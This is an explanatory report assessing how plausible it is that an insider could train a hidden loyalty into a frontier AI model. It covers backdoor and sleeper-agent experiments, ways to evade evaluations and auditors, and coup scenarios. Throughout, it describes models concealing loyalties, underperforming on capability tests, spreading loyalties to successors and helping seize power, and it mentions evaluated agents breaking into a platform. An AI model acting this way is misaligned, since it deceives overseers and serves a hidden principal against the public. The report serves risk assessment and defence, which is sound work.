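# How plausible it is that an insider could plant a secret loyalty in a frontier AI model

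## What a secret loyalty is and how a frontier model is made

A secret loyalty is a disposition in an artificial intelligence (AI) model to advance the interests of one person, company or state, called the model's principal. Someone deliberately trained it into the model and hid it from the people who run, test and use the model. The concern is mainly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, because governments and companies now rely on them for analysis, software and research. Analysts of AI-enabled coups count secret loyalties among the main ways a small group could seize power.

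A secret loyalty is possible because of how frontier models are made. Developers write ordinary software as instructions that a colleague can read, but a frontier model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that are set by training and that nobody can read like a program. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity* that security tools can flag a changed line of code, but poisoned training data can bias a model and leave no obvious trace in it. Insiders have the most direct access to that data. An insider here is anyone with authorised access to a model's data, code, weights or release process, from a contractor to the chief executive.

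### The definition and its two dimensions

Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, define a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, without anyone disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. Their definition also requires that someone intentionally caused the model to behave this way. Their examples of the actor, or principal, include a hostile state and an executive at an AI company.

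Loyalties vary along two dimensions in their scheme. Activation breadth is the range of circumstances in which the loyalty affects what the model does. At the low end, the loyalty takes effect only with a particular word, password or setting, and at the high end, the model checks every interaction for a chance to help the principal. Action breadth is how freely the model chooses what to do, from a single prescribed act to whatever it judges most useful. A loyalty is narrow if it shows only in set circumstances or through set actions, and broad if the model looks for opportunities everywhere and chooses its own actions.

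A secret loyalty can be narrow or broad. Suppose an engineer who owns shares in a shipping firm trains a model to score that firm's bid a little higher whenever a port authority asks it to compare tenders. This loyalty is narrow because the model behaves as advertised on every other subject. The loyalty would be broad if the head of an AI company trained its model to protect his position wherever it could, without listing the actions in advance. The model might then soften a critical passage when summarising a report for the board, do slightly worse work for a journalist investigating him, and try to pass the loyalty on when engineers use it to help build the next model.

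In a mixed case, a password might activate a model that then uses its own judgement, so the activation is narrow but the range of actions is wide. In Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, Tom Davidson lists a loyalty that needs no password among the three attacks that worry him most. Such a model would pursue its hidden goal all the time, using its full understanding of its own situation. His example goal is to advance person X's interests and to spread the same loyalty to other powerful AI systems.

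Researchers have built narrow secret loyalties. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three small open models to encourage violence or sabotage that would favour one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views in that direction. The loyalty showed in about 70 per cent of the test conversations that met this condition and in at most 2.5 per cent of similar conversations that did not. When a different politician took the principal's place, the rate was 1 per cent or less. In May 2026, Kwon and colleagues still considered it an open question whether anyone could build a broad loyalty with current methods.

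### What a secret loyalty is not

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, usually with a fixed response. For example, the model might write insecure code when a certain phrase appears in the prompt. Someone who plants a backdoor decides both when and how the model misbehaves, while someone who plants a broad loyalty gives the model a goal and leaves it to work out how to pursue it. In Lamerton and Roger's experiments, a fixed-trigger backdoor worked almost every time after fewer than 1,000 training examples. The model learned their loyalty much more slowly, which they attributed to the complexity of the behaviour.

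The distinction is still blurry, and usage varies. The post that accompanies their paper classes secret loyalties as a specific kind of backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne reserve the term for models that scheme on an attacker's behalf without any trigger, and they say the distinction depends more on the model's capability than on the attacker's technique. They suggest that the same tampering might produce a simple bias in one model and a schemer in a more capable successor.

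An openly biased model differs from one with a secret loyalty because its bias shows throughout its answers. If a model has absorbed a consistent sympathy for a ruling party, evaluators can detect it by asking repeatedly about politically sensitive subjects. Banerjee and Aarne therefore rank ideological bias as the least worrying form of subversion, though they add that developers find it hard to remove and that people disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

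A model may also obey its maker openly. OpenAI, for example, publishes a "chain of command" that puts its own hard rules above anything a developer or user asks for. A company could go further and announce that its model serves the chief executive. That might be dangerous, but customers, journalists and regulators would know about it. Kwon and colleagues think that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny could possibly deal with such open loyalties. Those pressures can't address a loyalty while it remains secret.

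Hidden goals can also arise by accident. Training reinforces behaviour, so a model may acquire a motive that produces the right behaviour in training but isn't the one its developers wanted. Such a motive could be almost anything, whereas a planted loyalty serves somebody, so investigators can list plausible principals and test for each, as Kwon and colleagues observe. An insider also has to touch data, code or weights, may leave traces in the logs, and may fear dismissal or prison. He needs one specific goal to take hold, while many different failures could produce an accidental one. But unlike a training process, an insider can study the laboratory's defences.

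Some models favour a particular person although nobody seems to have arranged it. In July 2025 Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, turned out to be checking Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called the behaviour unintended. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) found milder favouritism in an experiment with eight models from eight laboratories, several of them small or no longer current. The researchers asked each model how far a fictional company should cut an investment, and varied two sentences of its instructions so that it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. In some runs the company was about to miss the profit target on which the chief executive's $250,000 bonus depended; in others it was safely above the target. The threat to the bonus raised the recommended cut by 8.1 percentage points among models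 reporting to the chief executive and by 4.3 points among models reporting to the auditor. The difference between these increases is weak evidence on its own (p = 0.065). A follow-up with four of the models gave a clearer result. The threat raised the recommended cut by 8 points more when the bonus belonged to the model's own supervisor than when it belonged to another executive.

Nobody instructed these models to favour their company's leader. An assessor who finds such favouritism therefore can't conclude from that alone that someone tampered with the model, and could mistake a planted loyalty to a famous executive for an unintended effect of training.

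### From data to deployment

A laboratory makes a frontier model in stages, and different people control each stage. The first is data collection. Anthropic trained Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, on public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic text from other models, according to its *System Card* (2026). Data engineers write the crawlers that gather web pages and the filters that remove duplicates and unwanted material, while lawyers and purchasing staff handle licences. Outsiders can also reach this stage because anyone can publish a web page, but they cannot control whether their text survives the filters or has the effect they want.

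In pretraining, the model acquires its general knowledge by learning to predict text across all this data. Researchers choose the training recipe, and infrastructure engineers keep the computing clusters running. They save snapshots of the weights during training and record how well each one predicts text. Banerjee and Aarne note that crude tampering with the weights would show up as a sudden jump in error against that record.

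Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. Staff train the model on examples of good answers, then let it attempt tasks and reinforce the attempts that score well. They often work towards a model specification, a document that describes how the model should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Researchers design the tasks and the scoring, policy and safety specialists write guidance, and contract workers compare answers and try to provoke bad ones. Most of this data is private, so tampering with it generally requires inside access. Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably vet it less strictly than text from the open web, where the companies expect attacks.

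Evaluation teams then test the model. For the two Claude models, Anthropic reviewed training data, ran automated audits of behaviour and examined the model's internal activity, and outside bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute ran their own tests. Unless the company states otherwise, the published results are for the final snapshots. These results apply only to the weights that were tested, so an insider could evade the tests by replacing the weights afterwards. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want developers to sign saved weights cryptographically and verify them at every stage.

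Managers, safety reviewers and executives take part in approving a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three phases: research in sealed-off environments, use by the company's own employees, and external release. A safety review comes before each move to the next phase. An internal advisory group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI added a compulsory alignment evaluation for its Astra model before wider use by staff. In September 2026 it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that no frontier run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-reward part of training, should continue without structured safety documentation. Reviews sometimes lead a company to withhold a model. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its capabilities, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1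 Astra while it worked to meet its safety standards. Neither company gave suspected tampering as a reason.

At deployment, product engineers add standing instructions, classifiers that block certain requests, and monitoring. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights and differ only in such safeguards. These safeguards keep changing. Two days after publishing the system card, Anthropic recorded a change to how one of Fable 5's safeguards behaved. The weights change too, because laboratories keep training released models and developing successors. Each update gives an insider another opportunity to plant a loyalty, though ordinary training could also erode one planted earlier.

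Insiders differ in their access to these stages. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives, who can often override security controls, explain away unusual access and influence internal reviews. They also worry about junior researchers and engineers, who handle data and weights directly and whose actions attract less notice.

### What a published specification can show

A public specification does not show that a model was trained on nothing else. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) states that the Model Spec is "not a complete writeup of our entire training stack". The Spec describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave, usually at some point between the present and three months ahead, and omits the training recipe. Staff could train a model on every principle in the Spec and also on material left out of it, without making anything in the Spec false.

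Comparing the model's behaviour with the Spec only partly helps to reveal a secret loyalty. A departure from the Spec may be innocent, since OpenAI lists several ordinary causes: training lags behind revisions, sometimes teaches the wrong thing inadvertently, cannot cover every situation, and may generalise in unintended ways. Following the Spec is also weak evidence that the model has no such loyalty. OpenAI's test suite is designed to cover as many of the Spec's assertions as possible with a small number of examples, so it would almost certainly miss a loyalty that shows only in port tenders.

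Dozens of people at OpenAI have contributed text to the document, and staff from several departments approve changes to it. This protects the wording but doesn't let those people see every training run, and OpenAI says that nobody can hold the full set of behaviours and the training process in their head.

The specification is still useful to an assessor because it sets a public standard under which favouring a principal is a fault. OpenAI's specification also contains promises about purpose, such as the intention to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. Checking such a promise against what happened in training would require a log of training data, code and weight changes that no single person can secretly alter.

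### The question to answer

An assessor has to answer a conditional question. Given that an insider tries, how likely is a consequential loyalty to enter the model, survive the rest of training, pass inspection and reach deployment? A loyalty is consequential if it could change an important outcome in the principal's favour, or pass into later models that could. In symbols:

P(success | attempt) = P(enters) × P(survives | enters) × P(passes | survives) × P(deployed | passes)

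Each factor is the probability that a step succeeds, given that an insider makes the attempt and the earlier steps have succeeded. If each step had a 50 per cent chance of success, about 6 per cent of attempts would succeed; at 90 per cent, about 66 per cent would. Several mediocre defences can therefore combine into a good one, provided that they do not all share a weakness. An executive who can order a change to the training data may also be able to waive the review, so the estimate has to be made for a particular kind of insider and laboratory. The formula does not cover how often insiders try.

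Narrow and broad loyalties need separate estimates. An insider can produce a narrow loyalty with less training, and most tests will never recreate the circumstances in which it shows. Auditors who saw only the inputs and outputs of Lamerton and Roger's small models, and did not know the principal, failed to find the loyalty. But a narrow loyalty helps the insider only if he has guessed correctly, perhaps months ahead, where people will use the model and which action will matter. The engineer with the shipping shares might corrupt a tender but is unlikely to bring down a government.

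For a broad loyalty, the difficulty comes earlier, because the model has to pursue a general aim in situations that its training never contained while otherwise behaving normally. Specialists disagree about how hard this is, and no experiment has settled the question. Some argue that a large model has already learned who the world's powerful people are, what they want and how a covert supporter would act, so training only needs to make it adopt that role. Others reply that a model can learn about an aim without consistently pursuing it, and they expect that training it to pursue the aim would take far more data.

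Testers also get more chances to catch a disposition that is always active, unless the model is capable enough to hide it when it suspects a test. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models did not yet have the awareness and agency to scheme for an attacker, but thought they might gain both soon. That judgement may already be out of date. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models. If a broad loyalty escaped detection, the insider would not need to have foreseen the situations in which it would be useful. Once models do most of the work of building their successors, the loyalty could also pass to later models.

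## The case for ranking secret loyalties among the main routes to a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) sets out the main argument that a small group could use secret loyalties to take control of a country. The paper considers AI systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategy, persuasion, hacking and other skills useful for seizing power. It argues that coups have needed many cooperating people, that AI could replace those people, and that a loyalty planted inside an AI company could spread to the systems that governments and armies use. Historians can already check the first claim, but the other two depend on capabilities and decisions that are mostly still in the future.

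### Why coups have needed many people

In a military coup, part of the armed forces removes the government by force or the threat of force. In an executive coup, a leader who already holds office weakens the courts, the legislature and other checks until nothing constrains him, as happened gradually in Venezuela. Both kinds of coup need soldiers to seize buildings, officials to carry out orders, and workers to keep the economy running, and these people sometimes refuse. Davidson and colleagues cite the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when the two most senior officials at the US Justice Department left their posts rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon.

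A coup can succeed with very few active participants. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and only ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that few soldiers want to fight their comrades, so most side with whoever seems likely to win. The plotters therefore seize a radio station and announce that they have already won, and if nobody contradicts them, other units go along. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 episode of the AXRP podcast hosted by Daniel Filan, Davidson applied this reasoning to automated forces. He thought it might be enough for 10 per cent of the systems to be secretly loyal, provided the other 90 per cent did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

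So a coup needs a few people to act and many others to stand aside, then keep working for the new rulers. History supports this version of the premise. It makes a secret loyalty more useful to plotters, because they would not have to corrupt every system, but they could still fail if the remaining systems and people resisted. Davidson mentioned a military government in Ghana that returned power to civilians because discontent was so widespread. He thinks a regime with enough capable AI could replace the people who withdrew their cooperation.

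### Replacing those people with AI

Davidson and colleagues estimate the size of a possible AI workforce by dividing a company's computing power by that of a human brain. By 2030, the largest AI company might have enough chips for about 10²³ operations per second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. If AI became as efficient as the brain, the company could run the equivalent of between 1 million (10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷) and 10 billion (10²³ ÷ 10¹³) humans, day and night. The range is wide because nobody knows how much computation the brain performs, but even the lower figure would far exceed the staff of any AI company today.

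A million copies in a data centre could write software and plan a campaign, but to surround a parliament the plotters would also need robots and drones that fully replace soldiers, or some way of stopping human soldiers from intervening. Davidson and colleagues expect rivalry between states to push armies towards autonomous weapons, and they worry most about hasty deployment during a war or the threat of one. In April 2025, they acknowledged that all the dangers they described required AI far beyond what then existed. Models have improved a great deal since, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 displayed one of the relevant skills, but armies still consist of human soldiers.

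AI is also progressing unevenly across the skills that matter. Davidson told AXRP that an experiment on a Reddit debating forum had surprised him, because AI-written posts persuaded people better than almost all human ones. He was describing the experiment from memory, and the researchers were not expected to publish it. He thought AI would become good at political strategy later than at programming and mathematics, because a computer can check a program or a proof quickly, while the results of a political plan may take years to appear.

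Governments have adopted AI quickly for office work. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64 per cent of US federal employees used it daily or several times a week. They also report that the potential value of the Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. So many officials could end up using a compromised model. But a civil servant who asks a model to summarise a memo still decides what to do about it, and can refuse an illegal order. The premise requires AI to make the civil servant's decisions as well as write the summaries.

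If that happened, companies could threaten governments in a way they rarely have before. When Filan asked why arms manufacturers had never used their own weapons to stage a coup, Davidson said he knew of no case in which one had and gave two reasons. Weapons need soldiers, whom the state trains, and governments buy from several firms, which would have to conspire with one another. Fully autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and a company whose AI designed most of them would not need other firms' help.

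### How a hidden loyalty could reach the armed forces

In the scenario that Davidson and colleagues describe, the chief executive of an AI company has replaced most of his researchers with AI systems that obey him, and he tells those systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models pass the loyalty on to the successors they design. Eventually the company sells its models to the government, and defence contractors use them to design the software for drones and command systems. The models then build the loyalty into that software, or leave a hidden flaw that they can exploit later.

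Testing military AI systems when they are bought might come too late. The original tampering could have happened several model generations earlier, and the compromised models could have worked hard to prepare the military systems to pass their tests. Davidson and colleagues think inserting the first secret loyalty would be the hardest step, because other AI systems at the company might notice and object. Once loyal models were doing the research, they would help with later insertions, though any remaining human overseers could still discover them.

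This premise depends more on automated AI research than the rest of the argument does. It also requires the loyalty to survive repeated transfers. If it had a 90 per cent chance of surviving each of five transfers, it would survive all five 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). With a 70 per cent chance each time, that would fall to 17 per cent. These rates are illustrative, because broad loyalties are still unproven and there is no measured rate to use instead.

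Davidson had doubts about the last part of the route. He told AXRP that he did not expect a general-purpose model to control every drone directly. Instead, the model would have to help design hundreds of specialised systems, made by different teams and interacting in complicated ways, so that one person could command enough of them during a coup. Contractors might have people or independent AI systems check the designs. Armed forces already worry about foreign spies in AI companies and would have reason to look for such sabotage. He said the task might prove impossible.

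A government could also buy from more than one company. A loyalty planted in one company's model gives no reason to expect the same loyalty in a rival's, unless the same principal has penetrated both companies. Davidson suggested that two companies' models could audit each other, or that one could operate a robot while the other had the power to shut it down. This safeguard would weaken if one company drew far ahead, because rivals' models might be too weak to check the leading model's work and armies might feel compelled to rely on the leading company.

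Davidson and colleagues think the number of leading developers will probably shrink, because training costs are rising, AI research may start to accelerate itself, and governments may merge projects for security reasons. They acknowledge some contrary evidence from a dataset of the models that cost most to train, in which they found four developers from 2000 to 2020 and more than twenty since.

### Three risk factors that reinforce one another

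Secret loyalty is one of three risk factors in their account. The others are singular loyalty, where AI systems openly obey one leader or a small group, and exclusive access, where only a few people can use the most powerful AI for tasks such as planning, hacking and weapons design.

Openly obedient AI, secretly loyal AI and exclusive access to the best AI each make the others easier to obtain. A chief executive whose AI research systems openly obey him can order them to plant a hidden loyalty in the next model. If he also has exclusive access to the best research systems, outside auditors may lack the tools to find it. The secretly loyal model can extend his exclusive access by helping him fully while doing worse work for everyone else. It could also give his opponents bad advice and underperform on tests of its abilities so that regulators underestimate it. A president with exclusive access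 to a highly capable AI adviser could ask it how to get obedient systems into the army, and which of the army's existing systems would follow him in a coup.

In one fictional scenario, the US government merges its leading AI projects under a single director, who gradually replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. Fearing that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, he follows the advice of an AI system that only he can consult and has every future model made secretly loyal to him. No outside body has AI good enough to detect this. When the president later moves towards a war, the director uses the army's own robots to take power. The scenario is useful mainly because it shows how many things have to go wrong together. The director needs an obedient workforce, a long technical lead, no effective auditors, and an army automated with a single supplier's technology.

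Davidson and colleagues describe five routes to a coup, and only one of them requires a secret loyalty.

| Route | Must the armed forces already use autonomous systems? | Does it require a secret loyalty? |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI that obeys one leader | Yes | No, because the loyalty is open |
| Military AI with a hidden principal | Yes | Yes |
| Hacking of military AI | Yes | No, though loyal models could leave flaws to exploit |
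| Rapid, secret production of weapons | No | No |
| A conventional coup, or the gradual removal of checks on a leader, with AI help | No | No, though a loyal adviser could mislead opponents |

### What the authors concede

In April 2025 Davidson and colleagues wrote that it would "currently be very difficult" to insert a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing. Researchers could already train models to deceive users, but the deception was basic and easy to discover, and the training took a lot of technical work. They were therefore warning about a later period, when models would be better at concealment and AI systems could insert the loyalty.

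They also exclude simple backdoors. In a footnote, they explain that they mean broad loyalties, where a model reliably and flexibly pursues the interests of whoever really controls it, rather than showing a few pre-selected abnormal behaviours. This makes the experiments they cite as proof of concept weaker evidence. In the best known of these, researchers built "sleeper agents" that behaved well until a fixed cue, such as a particular year in the prompt, triggered a planted behaviour, which is closer to the backdoors that the footnote excludes. Lamerton and Roger's more recent models went beyond a fixed cue, but their loyalty was still narrow.

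Another footnote gives three reasons why detection might remain possible. Testers could observe a model's behaviour across an enormous variety of inputs, and they could examine the patterns of activity inside it. Creating the loyalty might also require a very particular kind of training, which would be easy to spot for anyone with access to the training data. But Davidson and colleagues note that a company might deny auditors this access on grounds of safety, national security or commercial secrecy, and that auditors might have weaker AI than the company they were inspecting. Their pessimism about detection thus depends partly on the powers society gives auditors, which legislators could change.

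They make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power. In the scenarios they find most plausible, the leader starts by seeking something much more modest. They believe countermeasures could reduce the danger to a very low level, but they accept that a powerful leader might remove many of them on the way to seizing power.

### Banerjee's three conditions

Writing on his own in May 2026, Dave Banerjee listed three conditions that must all hold at once for a secret loyalty to cause a catastrophe. The principal must be able to train the loyalty he intends. The model must be able to conceal it from developers and overseers. The model must also be capable enough, and deployed in the right places, to act on it.

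Banerjee thinks developers have already met the training condition, or nearly have. A model must understand its principal's aims, which he considers a low bar for current systems, and the training must not produce unintended behaviour. For example, an attempt to make a model quietly favour North Korea's leader might instead produce one that praises dictators in general, which users would soon notice. Banerjee sees little evidence that this problem will stop a determined insider. He relies on two experiments, one of them Lamerton and Roger's, in which planted loyalties worked as intended without affecting other behaviour. Those results support his view for narrow loyalties, but they are much weaker evidence about the broad loyalties that a coup would need.

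Banerjee is least certain about concealment. A human spy can think in private and pass notes in secret, but a developer can read much of a model's written reasoning and try to close every unmonitored communication channel. He compares the model to a spy permanently connected to a brain scanner. He expects this advantage to shrink as models become more capable, and does not think defenders can count on it to last.

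In his view, the condition about capability and placement was not yet met, but it would be once AI could do AI research by itself, because a loyal model could then train loyal successors without further help from the insider. He argues that either of two other developments would also be enough. AI could become far better than any human at persuading people, which he calls speculative, or it could gain substantial control over robots, which he thinks may take a long time. He expects secret loyalties to become a serious risk within a few years.

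Banerjee's threshold of automated research marks the point at which a loyalty could begin to spread from a model to the successors it trains, which could come well before a coup was possible. To seize power, the later models would still need control of weapons, decisive influence over officials, or some other source of force, so the doubts about military systems also apply to his argument. The early threshold matters more for prevention, because if a loyalty can pass unnoticed from one generation to the next, the best time to stop it may be years before any army buys the resulting models.

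### A main route need not be the likeliest one

In the AXRP interview, Davidson compared a coup led by a head of state with one led by an AI company, and said a president would not normally need a secret loyalty. The president could argue that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief, just as existing drones follow orders without checking whether they are lawful. Opponents would protest, but a president with enough support might win the argument and deploy the systems openly. Davidson thought this would violate the intentions behind the US Constitution, though he was not confident that its text ruled it out. He considered such coups a particularly large risk in China and Russia, where the leader already faces few checks.

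A company leader has one advantage over a president, because his company controls its most powerful AI from the start. But he has no public authority to demand that an army's robots obey him, so he would have to hide the loyalty from customers, regulators, his own staff and anyone who tested the model later. Davidson called this a "much higher technical hurdle". In August 2025 he thought a company would find it very hard to get away with a well-hidden loyalty, because models were still so unreliable and their personalities so haphazard. He suggested that even after AI had begun to accelerate its own development, a company might keep concluding that it would probably be caught.

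Filan also argued that an executive who can build a model that hides its loyalty from everyone else has reason to fear that it is hiding its own aims from him. Davidson was not convinced, because the company could teach the model to pass outsiders' tests while keeping more sophisticated ones for itself, and success on rehearsed tests would not show that the model could deceive its makers. Davidson accepted that a plotter would want to push his AI into the armed forces faster than his rivals did, and that an executive who worried about losing control would hesitate to do so. Such worry might restrain some executives, but it offers little protection against a reckless one.

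Secret loyalties deserve a high rank among the main routes to a coup, even if they are not the most likely one, because they could let someone with no claim to public office seize power with very few human accomplices, and because the public might have no warning. Open loyalty to a head of state involves fewer technical obstacles and may well be more probable, but opponents can see it and organise against it. Davidson and colleagues write that secret loyalties would most likely serve an executive at a leading AI project. That claim is about whom a secret loyalty would serve, and it doesn't imply that an executive is more likely than a president to stage a coup.

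Davidson told AXRP that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was 10 per cent, a figure he called "very made up". He thought it likely that a few companies would develop extremely powerful AI and that their leaders would use it to gain some influence. He was less sure that anyone would take a drastic step such as planting a secret loyalty, or that the plan would then work. If each of those two steps had a probability of 40 per cent, the chance of both would be 16 per cent, which he treated as roughly consistent with his estimate. He then wondered whether the total should be higher, because a president and a company offer separate routes to a coup.

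The summary of another interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, puts the chance of a coup involving any of the three risk factors at a similar 10 per cent over the next 30 years. Neither figure isolates secret loyalties, and both allow for the possibility that nobody tries, so neither can be used as the probability that an attempt would succeed.

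## Large engineering teams: who would have to help and who might notice

Leading AI laboratories employ thousands of people, and many of them handle a frontier model or its records before release. A data engineer might find a dataset that nobody can account for. Staff who run the computing clusters might see a training job that no project seems to need. Testers and colleagues who use unreleased models in their daily work might get odd answers. Any of these people can ask questions, refuse to continue, resign or call a journalist. Sceptics argue that an insider would have to get past all of them and keep the secret for years, when a single witness could expose it.

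Much of this case comes from people who worry about secret loyalties. Davidson and colleagues list whistleblowers among the checks that make it harder for a company to get away with misconduct. Davidson told AXRP that a company considering planting a loyalty couldn't predict what outsiders would test for, or what its own employees would try with their better tools. Davidson also said that the company might be unable to delete every record of the training data, and that if a copy of the weights survived, someone could examine it five years later with a test invented in the meantime. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee writes that the training would probably be too hard for a lone researcher without a great deal of help from AI. An insider who needs human help has to approach colleagues, and any of them might report it.

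### Employees, accomplices and witnesses

The argument does not distinguish among the number of people the laboratory employs, the number who must knowingly help the insider, and the number who would see evidence of tampering and understand it.

Total headcount is the easiest of these figures to find but the least useful, because it includes recruiters, lawyers and sales staff, who never see a training run. Banerjee guesses that 500 to 2,000 technical insiders across the frontier laboratories have access to training infrastructure. The figure is rough because he was listing people whom a secret loyalty might serve, not counting staff. Split equally among four companies, it would be 125 to 500 people each.

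An insider might need very few accomplices. An engineer who starts a training job with a colleague's dataset contributes to the result without knowing what the data will do. Davidson and colleagues also point out that a few insiders could do a lot if a foreign state helped them with hacking and research, because much of the work would then happen outside the laboratory. On the podcast AXRP, Davidson said that an ideal coalition would include both the people who train the model and the people who test it, but he thought the testers might not be needed if the trainers could see exactly how the tests worked. He and the host, Daniel Filan, then admitted that neither knew how the laboratories were organised internally.

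The sceptical argument depends most on overseers, meaning people who can see what an insider does to a model and can object, report it or stop it. Access to the evidence does not make someone an effective overseer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a laboratory has 4,000 employees, of whom 200 can open the store that holds its post-training data. Forty work on the project that uses a particular dataset, ten have read some of its examples, and three know the project well enough to see that those examples serve no legitimate purpose. Someone who counts all the employees and someone who counts only the three informed witnesses can reach opposite conclusions about the same laboratory.

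Team members might not detect a secret loyalty by reading the training data. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which even an AI judge that knew what to look for could not filter out the harmful training examples. In such a case, team members would have to notice something else, such as an unexplained experiment or a colleague's evasive answer.

### The chance that nobody reports

Suppose that *n* people see evidence and understand it, and each reports it with probability *p*, regardless of what the others do. The chance that nobody reports is then

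P(nobody reports) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Chance that each witness reports | 3 witnesses | 30 witnesses | 100 witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 74% | 37% |
| 5% | 86% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 51% | 0.1% | effectively zero |

If each informed witness had a 5 per cent chance of reporting, a plot with 100 witnesses would almost certainly come out, but one with three would probably stay secret. The result depends almost as much on people's willingness to report as on the number of witnesses, and nobody has measured that willingness for this kind of tampering. A report also has to reach someone who takes it seriously. If only one report in five led to a proper investigation, each witness's chance of prompting one would fall to 1 per cent, and a plot with 30 witnesses would have a 74 per cent chance of escaping investigation.

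The formula also assumes that witnesses decide independently, but colleagues at a laboratory share managers, information and fears. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a respected manager gives an explanation that satisfies everyone. If he does, nobody reports. If he doesn't, each witness reports with probability 10 per cent, so the average is still 5 per cent. With 100 witnesses, the chance of silence is now

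0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 50%

instead of 0.6 per cent. However many people the laboratory adds to the project, the figure can't fall below 50 per cent while they all trust the same manager.

Secrecy between teams reduces the number of people who can put the evidence together. One team might know where a dataset came from and another how the model changed after training on it, but neither would know enough to be suspicious. But laboratories have good reasons to separate teams. Davidson wanted to keep the testers' code away from the trainers so that nobody could prepare a model for the tests. Banerjee and Aarne recommend dividing the work of filtering training data so that no insider understands the whole process, though they concede that this lowers productivity and concentrates power in the few researchers who do understand it. A laboratory could keep most of the benefit of separating teams by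 giving only a small independent group access to every team's records, so that someone can still put the evidence together.

Fear of being fired can make everyone less willing to report, especially after a colleague has lost his job for complaining. But one person's objection sometimes encourages others who had been hesitating, and several consistent accounts are harder to dismiss than one.

### Grimes's model of how long secrets last

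The belief that conspiracies fail because somebody talks is an old one. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, notes that it apparently goes back to Machiavelli. A much-cited attempt to put numbers on it came from David Robert Grimes, who wanted to test claims such as that NASA had faked the Moon landings. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, calculated the probability *L* that a secret has come out after *t* years as

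L = 1 − e^(−φt), where φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)^N

Here *N* is the number of people who know the secret and *p* is each person's chance of leaking it in a given year. Grimes derives φ, the expected number of leaks a year, the same way as the reporting formula, by subtracting from one the chance that nobody talks.

He estimated *p* from three scandals. In each, he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50 per cent by the time the secret came out, and worked backwards from the number of people involved.

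| Scandal | People Grimes counted | Years until exposure | Estimated leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US National Security Agency's (NSA) PRISM programme of internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| Misleading forensic evidence from the FBI's laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 |

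Grimes used the lowest rate, to give conspirators the benefit of the doubt. Even so, he found that a plot with constant membership could have no more than about 2,500 people to keep its chance of exposure over five years below 5 per cent. The limit for ten years was about 1,250. If all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965 had known of a faked Moon landing, the secret would almost certainly have come out within four years.

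Sceptics can draw little support from Grimes's model for the much smaller groups that could plant a secret loyalty. If 30 people tried to keep a secret for two years, his lowest rate implies about a 0.025 per cent chance of exposure, and his highest about 1.5 per cent. Grimes concluded that conspiracies probably stay secret because few people know about them, not because those people are unusually discreet.

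Both rates depend on very poor data. Hagen objects that Grimes used the size of whole institutions, although few of the NSA's 30,000 employees can have known the full extent of PRISM. Grimes knew this and deliberately chose large numbers to keep his estimates of *p* low. The FBI scandal, for example, centred on 28 hair analysts, at least 26 of whom had given misleading testimony. Using those 28 instead of the 500 in Grimes's calculation raises the annual leak rate to about 0.44 per cent per person. At that rate, 30 people keeping a secret for two years would face a 22 per cent chance of exposure.

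Another of Hagen's criticisms suggests an error in the opposite direction. All three scandals became public, and nobody can count the conspiracies that stayed secret, so the sample may make secrets look harder to keep than they are. Grimes acknowledged this possibility but thought his other assumptions more than offset it. Three such different cases are too few to check whether he was right.

One equation in the original paper also gave wrong answers when the number of conspirators changed over time. Grimes (2016) replaced it in *Correction* a few weeks after publication, and his conclusions about groups of constant size stood. The corrected model, which he used again in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, still treats leaks as independent events, so it has the same weakness as the simpler reporting formula.

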